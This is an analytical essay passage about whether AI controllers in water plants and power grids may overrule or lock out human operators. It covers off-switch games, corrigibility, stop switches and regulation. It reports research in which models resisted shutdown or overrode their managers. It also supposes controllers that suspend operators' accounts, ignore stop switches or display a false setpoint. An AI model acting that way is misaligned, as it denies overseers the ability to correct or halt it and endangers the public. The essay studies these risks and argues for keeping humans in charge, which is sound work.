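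A person who is alerted must also have time to respond. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports on a competition in which AI agents ran a simulated grid and could alert an operator. The organisers treated 35 minutes' warning of a failure as ideal and less than ten as too little for the operator to study the problem properly. To limit demands on the operator's attention, agents could hold at most three alarms and regained 1.5 a day. The best agent gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures. Other failures came too soon after a line went down for a useful warning. The competition used a formula in place of a human operator, so it doesn't show how quickly a real one would have understood the problem.

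In daily use, Waymo's driverless taxis can request advice from remote workers in uncertain situations, but the workers do not drive them, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 workers were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or about one for every 43.

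That arrangement failed during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but that their requests for confirmation created a backlog and delayed responses. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

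Water utilities that shared a remote supervisor could have the same problem. If one supervisor covers 40 small waterworks and each has a false alarm every ten days, the supervisor gets four calls a day, which is manageable. But if a storm triggers 20 calls at once and each takes ten minutes, the last operator waits more than three hours. As a partial remedy, *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) suggests letting an agent keep looking for the answer while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds one. A controller could cancel its call if a hand test explained the odd dose.

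Handing a problem over to a person takes time even when someone answers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, found that people could make up for the limits of a customer service AI, but the chats they took over ran 40.8% longer than comparable ones that people had handled from the start. A supervisor joining a plant emergency halfway through would probably need extra time too.

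Senator Markey's office reports that every driverless car company it questioned claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on that claim. A plant should test whether its AI system ignores dangerous advice from operators before relying on it to do so.

### Matching commands to responses at a water plant

The vendor Xylem Vue says in a July press release, Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations*, that AI systems for utilities can define which critical decisions need human validation. The table below shows one possible way to divide these decisions at the plant that normally doses lye at 100 parts per million and has a hard limit of 200. It assumes treated water spends a day in storage, as at Oldsmar, so the plant can often carry out a doubtful command and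 hold back the water until somebody tests it.

No row leads to a lockout. The closest is ending a suspicious remote session, which leaves the control room working.

| Command | Usual response | If the evidence is suspicious | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise lye from 100 to 110 | Carry it out and record it | Ask for a reason and call a colleague | Carry it out and watch the pH |
| Raise lye from 100 to 180 | Ask for a reason | Delay it for ten minutes while a colleague checks a water sample | Carry it out, but hold the treated water for testing |
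| Raise lye to 11,100 | Refuse | Refuse and alert a colleague | Refuse |
| Stop the lye pump in an emergency | Carry it out at once | Carry it out at once and alert a colleague | Leave the pump off and hold any water outside the pH limits |
| Stop disinfection | Carry it out, but release no undisinfected water | Do the same and alert a colleague | Supply customers from storage and keep calling for help |
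| Run a dosing pump by hand | Allow it for up to an hour | Allow it and send a colleague to the pump | Let the timer end manual dosing |
| Disable the pH shutdown | Require dual approval | Have the software choose the second approver | Keep the shutdown on |
| Change a dose from an unknown remote device | Refuse and leave the control room live | End the remote session and call the account's owner | Keep remote access closed |

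## Who should have the last word

Most disagreements between an operator and an AI controller should end with a phone call, a second water sample or a colleague's approval. Some won't, and then either the human or the AI has to prevail. For example, an operator may insist on a command after the AI has objected, or a supervisor may try to switch the AI off while it still rates the supervisor as a threat.

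### The argument for an intent gate

The case for letting the machine prevail rests on four premises:

1. Some commands cause mass, irreversible harm.
2. Some authorised people will give them.
3. An AI controller can sometimes tell.
4. Human checks may be too slow.

If all four are true, sometimes only the AI controller will be able to prevent a disaster. Never allowing it to overrule an operator means accepting those disasters.

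Control rooms can do great harm, but a critic could reply that a plant is badly protected if a single command can cause mass harm. A pump that is too small to poison a city can't do so on anyone's orders. The defender's best answer is that limits can't cover everything. Grid operators open circuit breakers to protect equipment, so no rule can forbid it outright, and someone at every plant must be able to change the limits. A single command can therefore cause mass harm, but only a few of the commands an operator gives could do so.

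Authorised people do sometimes deliberately harm the people they serve, as the Germanwings co-pilot did. A national regulator has more reason than a plant manager to want a gate against this. At the invented rate used earlier, one malicious session in 100,000, a single waterworks would face an attack about once every 27 years, but 1,000 similar waterworks would together face 36 or 37 a year. The regulator would also have to answer for the false alarms at all 1,000 plants, about 36,500 a year at a 1% rate.

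The third premise depends heavily on the word "sometimes". If an operator types a threat to poison the town and then disables the pH shutdown, the AI has evidence that would convince any colleague. A defender could restrict the gate to cases like that, where it would make few mistakes. But an insider who knows about the gate will keep quiet, and an intruder can get an honest operator locked out by typing the threat from that operator's account. A gate this narrow would mostly catch impulsive attackers. That would be useful, but a much simpler alert to the supervisor would catch many of the same people.

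Speed is the most persuasive argument for letting an AI refuse operators' commands. No supervisor could keep up with software like the attackers used in Ukraine. However, an AI can hold a command as quickly as it can refuse one, and people can then decide whether to carry it out. This works wherever waiting is safe, as it would have been at Oldsmar. Where waiting is dangerous, for example when an operator is cutting power to a line that has fallen on a road, a wrongful refusal is dangerous too, and people would have no time to correct it.

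Even if all four premises are true, the argument also requires that the AI controller's errors do less harm than the attacks it stops.

### The argument against

The opposing case has three premises:

1. The inference from behaviour to intent is unreliable.
2. The AI controller may itself be wrong, compromised or misaligned.
3. A machine that can exclude its overseers removes the means of correcting it.

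The false alarm rates show that a machine's judgment of whether an operator can be trusted is unreliable. A defender can point out that people are bad at this too, since pilots who flew with the Germanwings co-pilot noticed nothing wrong. The machine should be compared with the colleagues it would replace, but nobody has done that in a control room. However, a supervisor's mistaken suspicion usually affects one operator, who can appeal to somebody else, while the same system installed at 50 plants would make the same mistake at all of them. Unreliability is therefore a stronger objection to giving the machine the final decision than to letting it raise an alarm.

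Thapa and colleagues show how a compromised AI could mislead a grid company. An attacker tampers with a document, a model update or another source that the company's AI assistant relies on. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action that looks consistent with procedure, and a tired operator accepts it. An intent gate would make this worse, because an operator who spotted the problem and refused the recommendation would be departing from procedure, and the gate could lock out the only person who had noticed the attack.

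An AI can also be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its designers did not intend. One symptom would be resistance to being turned off. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on testing how AI agents respond to shutdown, cites work by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish that found that some frontier models resisted shutdown when their tasks were unfinished.

One reason to trust operators over the AI system, even though they too can be compromised by a bribe or a threat, is that other people can overrule, dismiss or arrest a bad operator without that operator's cooperation. If the fault is in an AI system that controls everyone's access, the people who would correct it have to get past it first.

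Defenders have a good answer to the third premise. A gate could exclude one operator and still let a supervisor or an off-site engineer switch it off, so people could still correct the system. This answer works if the gate has no power over the person holding the switch and that person can be reached at any hour. It also concedes the main point, because a human has the last word in a plant built this way. It leaves open which human that should be.

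### What corrigibility asks of a controller

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a corrigible system more narrowly, as one that will not work against people to prevent them from using a safe shutdown procedure once they have it ready. The paper also compares an AI to an employee. An employer who cannot correct an employee can still end the contract, but the owner of an AI that can block its own removal does not have that fallback.

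Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues proposed criteria for corrigibility in 2015, and *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) condenses them to four. This table applies those four to a water plant.

| Criterion | What it would mean for an AI controller |
|---|---|
| It has an incentive to shut down when somebody presses the button | It hands the dosing pumps over when an operator orders it to |
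| It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button | It doesn't lock people out of the screen or room where the button is |
| It has no incentive to press the button itself | It doesn't drop out whenever the water becomes hard to treat |
| It creates other agents only if they obey shutdown too | Any software it has set running stops when it stops |

An intent gate conflicts most directly with the second criterion. It can lock out an operator who is trying to stop a malfunctioning controller, just as a system designed to preserve itself would, even though its designers would say its purpose is to protect the public.

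A sufficiently capable AI can have a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. If its objective is to keep the pH within limits, for example, it can't do that once it is off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) sorts the proposed remedies into three approaches. Designers can adjust the AI's rewards so that it is indifferent to being shut down, build it to behave as if shutdown will never happen, or leave it uncertain about its objective so that it has something to learn from the people who want to stop it.

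### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the mathematics of the approach based on uncertainty. Their game has a human, H, and a robot, R, that wants to do whatever is best for H but isn't sure what that is. R is considering an action with an unknown value to H, and it has three choices:

- act at once, bypassing H, and get whatever the action is worth;
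- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that H can either allow it or switch R off.

If H is rational, H allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so by waiting, R gets the benefit of the good cases and avoids the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational H is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if R thinks the action could be either good or bad. R doesn't need a special rule telling it to obey, because H's decision is evidence of whether the action is good.

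Suppose an AI controller is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so switching off, which is worth 0, is better. Deferring to a human who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth:

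0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

This is above 0 as long as *e* is below 6/14, or about 0.43, so the human is still worth asking even if they are wrong two times in five.

The margin is that wide because the AI is uncertain. The next table uses the same payoffs and varies only the AI's confidence that the action is good.

| Confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is best while *e* is below |
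|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |

A controller that is 99% confident would bypass an operator who errs 5% of the time, which is the right decision if its confidence is justified. But if the true figure is 60%, acting is worth −2, while deferring would have been worth 5.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise caution designers that an AI which overrates its own judgement will be hard to correct. They add that an AI with too little confidence is useless because it can't tell which actions are worth proposing.

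Some people shouldn't have access to an off switch at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch, because the car can determine what it should do and the toddler can't judge that. An advocate of intent gates could compare a hostile operator to the toddler, but the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a gate has trouble establishing that an operator is hostile, while anyone can see that the passenger is a toddler.

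### Whose aims the controller serves

The game assumes that the robot serves the person with the switch. If that person is a saboteur, the robot's goal is to give the saboteur what they want, so deferring is still correct by the game's standard. A water plant needs a controller that serves the people who drink the water, so the game's reassuring result does not automatically apply to it.

Suppose instead that the payoffs measure the public's welfare and that a hostile operator always makes the wrong choice, so that *e* is 1 for that person. Deferring to them in the first example is worth 6 − 14 = −8, which is worse than either alternative. *The Off-Switch Game* has a general result to match. When R's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is:

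Δ = σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*

Here *s* measures how much more likely H is, on average, to approve an action as it gets better, and *c* is the chance that H overrules R's best guess. If H approves harmful actions and blocks good ones, *s* is negative, so waiting is never the best choice.

The operator may not be a saboteur, though. Let *h* be the probability that the operator is hostile, and suppose honest operators err 5% of the time. The chance of a wrong choice is then *h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.05. In the 60% example, this reaches 43% only when *h* is about 40%. Ordinary suspicion barely weakens the case for letting the human decide. An alarm that raises *h* to 0.1%, as in the earlier base-rate calculation, lowers the value of deferring from 5.30 to 5.29.

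Catastrophic stakes change this, because if the bad outcome is −20,000 instead of −20, deferring is better than switching off only while *e* is below about 0.075%, a standard that few people could meet. Acting at once would be even worse, so by this calculation the best choice is not to act. A fixed limit would prevent the action whoever the operator is. The game's assumption that switching off is worth 0 also suits a robot better than a waterworks, where a stopped pump can leave a town without safe water.

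*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier version of the game for representing an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise their own utility, an assumption it calls counterintuitive. That criticism seems right for people who are merely confused. But a saboteur can be described fairly well as someone who minimises the public's utility, and that model deserves more study than it has had.

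Honest operators and controllers can also disagree because they know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when each side sees only part of the situation, an AI may have an incentive to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational. An AI can always defer to a rational human who knows everything, but no control room has such a person. The operator may have tested the water by hand, while the controller has a thousand readings that nobody has time to look at. *Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which an AI that learns human values will reliably obey a shutdown request. Two of these are that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the AI knows what the human has observed, and a plant would regularly violate both.

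The natural remedy is for the operator and the controller to share information before deciding. The operator can enter the result of the hand test, which the controller did not have, and the controller can show the operator its reasons. *The Oversight Game* (2025) usefully extends the original model by letting an AI choose repeatedly between acting and asking, so that it can learn to act alone when it is safe and defer when the risk is high.

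### Carey's objection

The off-switch game guarantees deference only if the designers have given the AI an accurate picture of what it is uncertain about. Carey objects that people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake.

In one of Carey's examples, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign in the AI's reward function, so that it values the −50 outcome at +54. A faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human says, because it values both possible outcomes, at 2 and 54, above the safe action's 1. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, and the average result is a loss because no outcome is worth more than 2.

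Adding a shutdown command does not help if the AI decides for itself whether to obey. The faulty AI expects to gain either 2 or 54 by carrying on and 0 by shutting down, so it carries on. Its uncertainty about the human's wishes makes no difference, because nothing it could learn about them would change its choice.

Carey then gives the AI a hard-coded rule to shut down whenever the human says so. The human can now order the safe action first, then a shutdown if the AI disobeys. A working AI earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. The shutdown rule is a small piece of working code, but it turns a losing game into a winning one even though the rest of the AI may be faulty.

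The improvement disappears if the AI can avoid situations where the human can press the button. Carey examines two repairs. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working AI switch itself off, so the human gets nothing from it. Compensating the AI for exactly what it would lose by shutting down is better, but then even a trivial gain from avoiding the button is enough to make the AI avoid it.

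These games are built to show that failure is possible, and the 10% error rate is invented, so they cannot be used to estimate how often real systems would ignore a shutdown command. They do show why the power to lock people out is unusually dangerous. An AI controller that can suspend accounts could use that power to avoid being switched off. If its model of hostile behaviour contains an error, it might classify attempts to switch it off as evidence of sabotage, and each further attempt would make it more certain.

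Carey recommends relying on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers can verify. At a plant, that module could be a physical switch that stops the AI's commands from reaching the pumps, regardless of the AI's opinion of the person pressing it.

### Stopping the AI without stopping the plant

If anyone in the control room can use a stop switch, saboteurs there can use it too. The harm they can do depends on what the switch stops. Stopping disinfection can make people ill, but if the switch stops only the AI controller and a conventional controller keeps dosing the water, the plant runs about as it did before it bought the AI, with its limits, alarms and safety systems still working.

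An honest operator who can't press such a switch may be unable to stop a faulty controller from damaging the plant, while a hostile operator who presses it gains little beyond getting rid of the AI's objections. If wrongly refusing an honest stop command would do 1,000 units of harm and obeying a hostile one would do 10, then under the cost rule from the previous section the AI should obey unless the probability of hostility is above 99%. With a threshold that high, there is no point in having software estimate the probability. The AI should accept the stop command from any authorised person and tell a colleague that it has done so.

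This reasoning depends on a working fallback. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise plants to make sure any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control, and to include ways of bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety and incident plans. They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills needed to run the equipment without it. If a plant has let those skills fade, or removed the old controller to save money, switching off the AI becomes dangerous. Some grid functions act within milliseconds and have no manual equivalent, so their fallback has to be another automatic system.

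The switch should also leave no part of the AI running. If the AI has started other agents or can also reach the pumps through a vendor's remote connection, pressing the switch may stop only the part that people can see. Plants should test the switch with the AI running, the way Massachusetts makes water suppliers test their interlocks.

### What the rules require

Lawmakers and security agencies have begun to address human control of AI in infrastructure, with very different degrees of force.

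| Rule | Status | Human power to stop the AI | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law for high-risk systems | Required, where appropriate and proportionate | Applies to infrastructure from 2 December 2027 |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | State law | Not required | In force since 2025 |
| Guidance from nine national agencies | Voluntary | Recommended | Published 3 December 2025 |

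The European Commission's *Article 14* requires designers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The assigned overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

These obligations were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline gives the new date for critical infrastructure as 2 December 2027. It attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, most of which were still in development in October.

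Whether Article 14 would cover an intent gate depends on how regulators classify the gate. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines set three conditions for infrastructure AI to count as high-risk. The system must be a safety component, it must be used in running a listed service such as water or electricity, and the company using it must be one that a government has designated a critical entity. Systems used solely for cybersecurity are excluded. Systems already in use before the deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030.

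A vendor might therefore want to market an intent gate as a cybersecurity product, but the draft examples make that hard to justify. The excluded tool on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page monitors network traffic on a power grid, alerts security staff and operates independently of the systems that control the equipment. An intent gate sits between the operator and the equipment. It seems closer to an example the Commission would include, an AI that looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdown procedures.

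If Article 14 applies, it would not necessarily forbid lockouts. It protects the people assigned to oversee the AI, who need not include every operator on shift. A plant could assign oversight to a supervisor and let the gate suspend an operator, as long as the supervisor can reverse the decision. But at a small waterworks, the night operator may be the only overseer on duty, and locking that person out would defeat the article's purpose.

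Article 14 also contains a precedent for distrusting a machine's judgement about a person. When certain AI systems identify somebody remotely from biometric data, such as their face, the organisation using them may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. Intent is harder to establish than identity, so it would be strange to require less human confirmation before acting on an AI's judgement of someone's intent.

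A Montana bill originally would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. The amended bill published by the Montana Legislature shows that they also cut a duty to test a plan for running the facility without the AI and to review it each year.

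The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) instead requires the facility to develop a reasonable risk management policy, but only after it has deployed the system. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The act's definition of critical AI excludes cybersecurity technology and systems intended to detect deviations from an existing pattern of decisions, so the part of an intent gate that flags unusual operators might be exempt from even this mild requirement. A gate that also decides whether to withhold control would be harder to exclude, but the act's coverage depends on whether a system makes a "consequential decision", a term the act does not define.

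The December 2025 guidance is the most directly relevant of the three, although it isn't binding. Its publishers include CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. They write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because it may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can hallucinate, producing false information that sounds plausible.

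The agencies define safety as protection against physical harm to people and property. Deciding whether an operator may change a chemical dose surely qualifies, so an intent gate that ran on a language model would go against their advice. The warning applies less strongly to the older kinds of machine learning that plants use to predict how equipment will behave, which the agencies treat as typical of the control layers. But those models don't take messages or shift notes as input, so their data contains little evidence of anyone's intentions.

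The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and comparing the expected number of false alarms with the base rate of real events. They conclude that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. Although this is more a statement about responsibility than a technical finding, in practice it means that a plant can hardly hold an operator responsible for safety while a machine is preventing that operator from acting.

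### Declining to help and resisting oversight

AI developers have had to answer a similar question about what their own models should do when they think the person instructing them is wrong or dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents describing how their models should behave, and both companies distinguish refusing to take part from fighting the people in charge.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models allows Claude to act as a conscientious objector. Claude may disagree openly and decline a task it considers sufficiently unethical, but it may not express disagreement through deception, sabotage, escaping to other computers, or resisting shutdown or retraining. The constitution also warns that refusals can be unsafe if Claude uses them as leverage. When Claude objects, it should aim to avoid taking part, without trying to steer what others do.

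The constitution even covers what Claude should do if it has strong evidence that its chain of authority has been compromised, for instance because someone has stolen the model. Claude should then withdraw its help and become passive, but still not resist shutdown. This is the closest either document comes to describing an AI that distrusts its overseers, and the prescribed response is much milder than locking operators out.

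The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec reaches a similar position through different rules. Models follow instructions according to a chain of command, with OpenAI's rules at the top, and may refuse requests that those rules prohibit. They must not adopt goals of their own, such as self-preservation, evading shutdown or enforcing laws or morality. When a model works autonomously, the agreed scope of its work must include a shutdown timer, and the model must wind down when the time runs out unless someone renews the approval.

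The main difference between the documents is that Anthropic's leaves refusals more to the model's ethical judgement, while OpenAI's relies more on ranked rules. At a plant, OpenAI's approach would make refusals easier to predict, but Anthropic's might cope better with a harmful command that the rules don't cover.

| The AI controller's response to an operator it distrusts | Kind of response |
|---|---|
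| Refuses a dose and gives the reason | Declining |
| Stops controlling the pumps and hands them to the fallback controller | Declining |
| Displays the new setpoint but keeps the old one | Resisting, by deception |
| Suspends the operator's account on its own initiative | Resisting |
| Ignores the stop switch | Resisting |

The answer in the row about suspending an account depends on who decided to suspend it. Both documents let the business deploying a model restrict what its users can do, and in a control room the operators would be users. If a plant's owner instructs the model to suspend suspicious accounts, the model is following the owner's policy when it does so. The documents mainly protect the developer's and the owner's ability to correct the AI. They give an operator on the night shift much less protection, so the plant has to provide it.

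Written principles also don't guarantee behaviour, as the models that overrode their managers in Lynch and colleagues' simulated laboratory showed.

The distinction is also difficult to apply to infrastructure. When a chatbot declines to write something, the user can write it themselves or ask somebody else. But if an AI controller is the only way to run the pumps and it refuses to restart the water supply, the operator can't restart it either, so the controller has in effect made the decision. Declining leaves the decision with people only if they have another way to carry it out, such as a conventional controller, a hand valve or a switch beside the pump.
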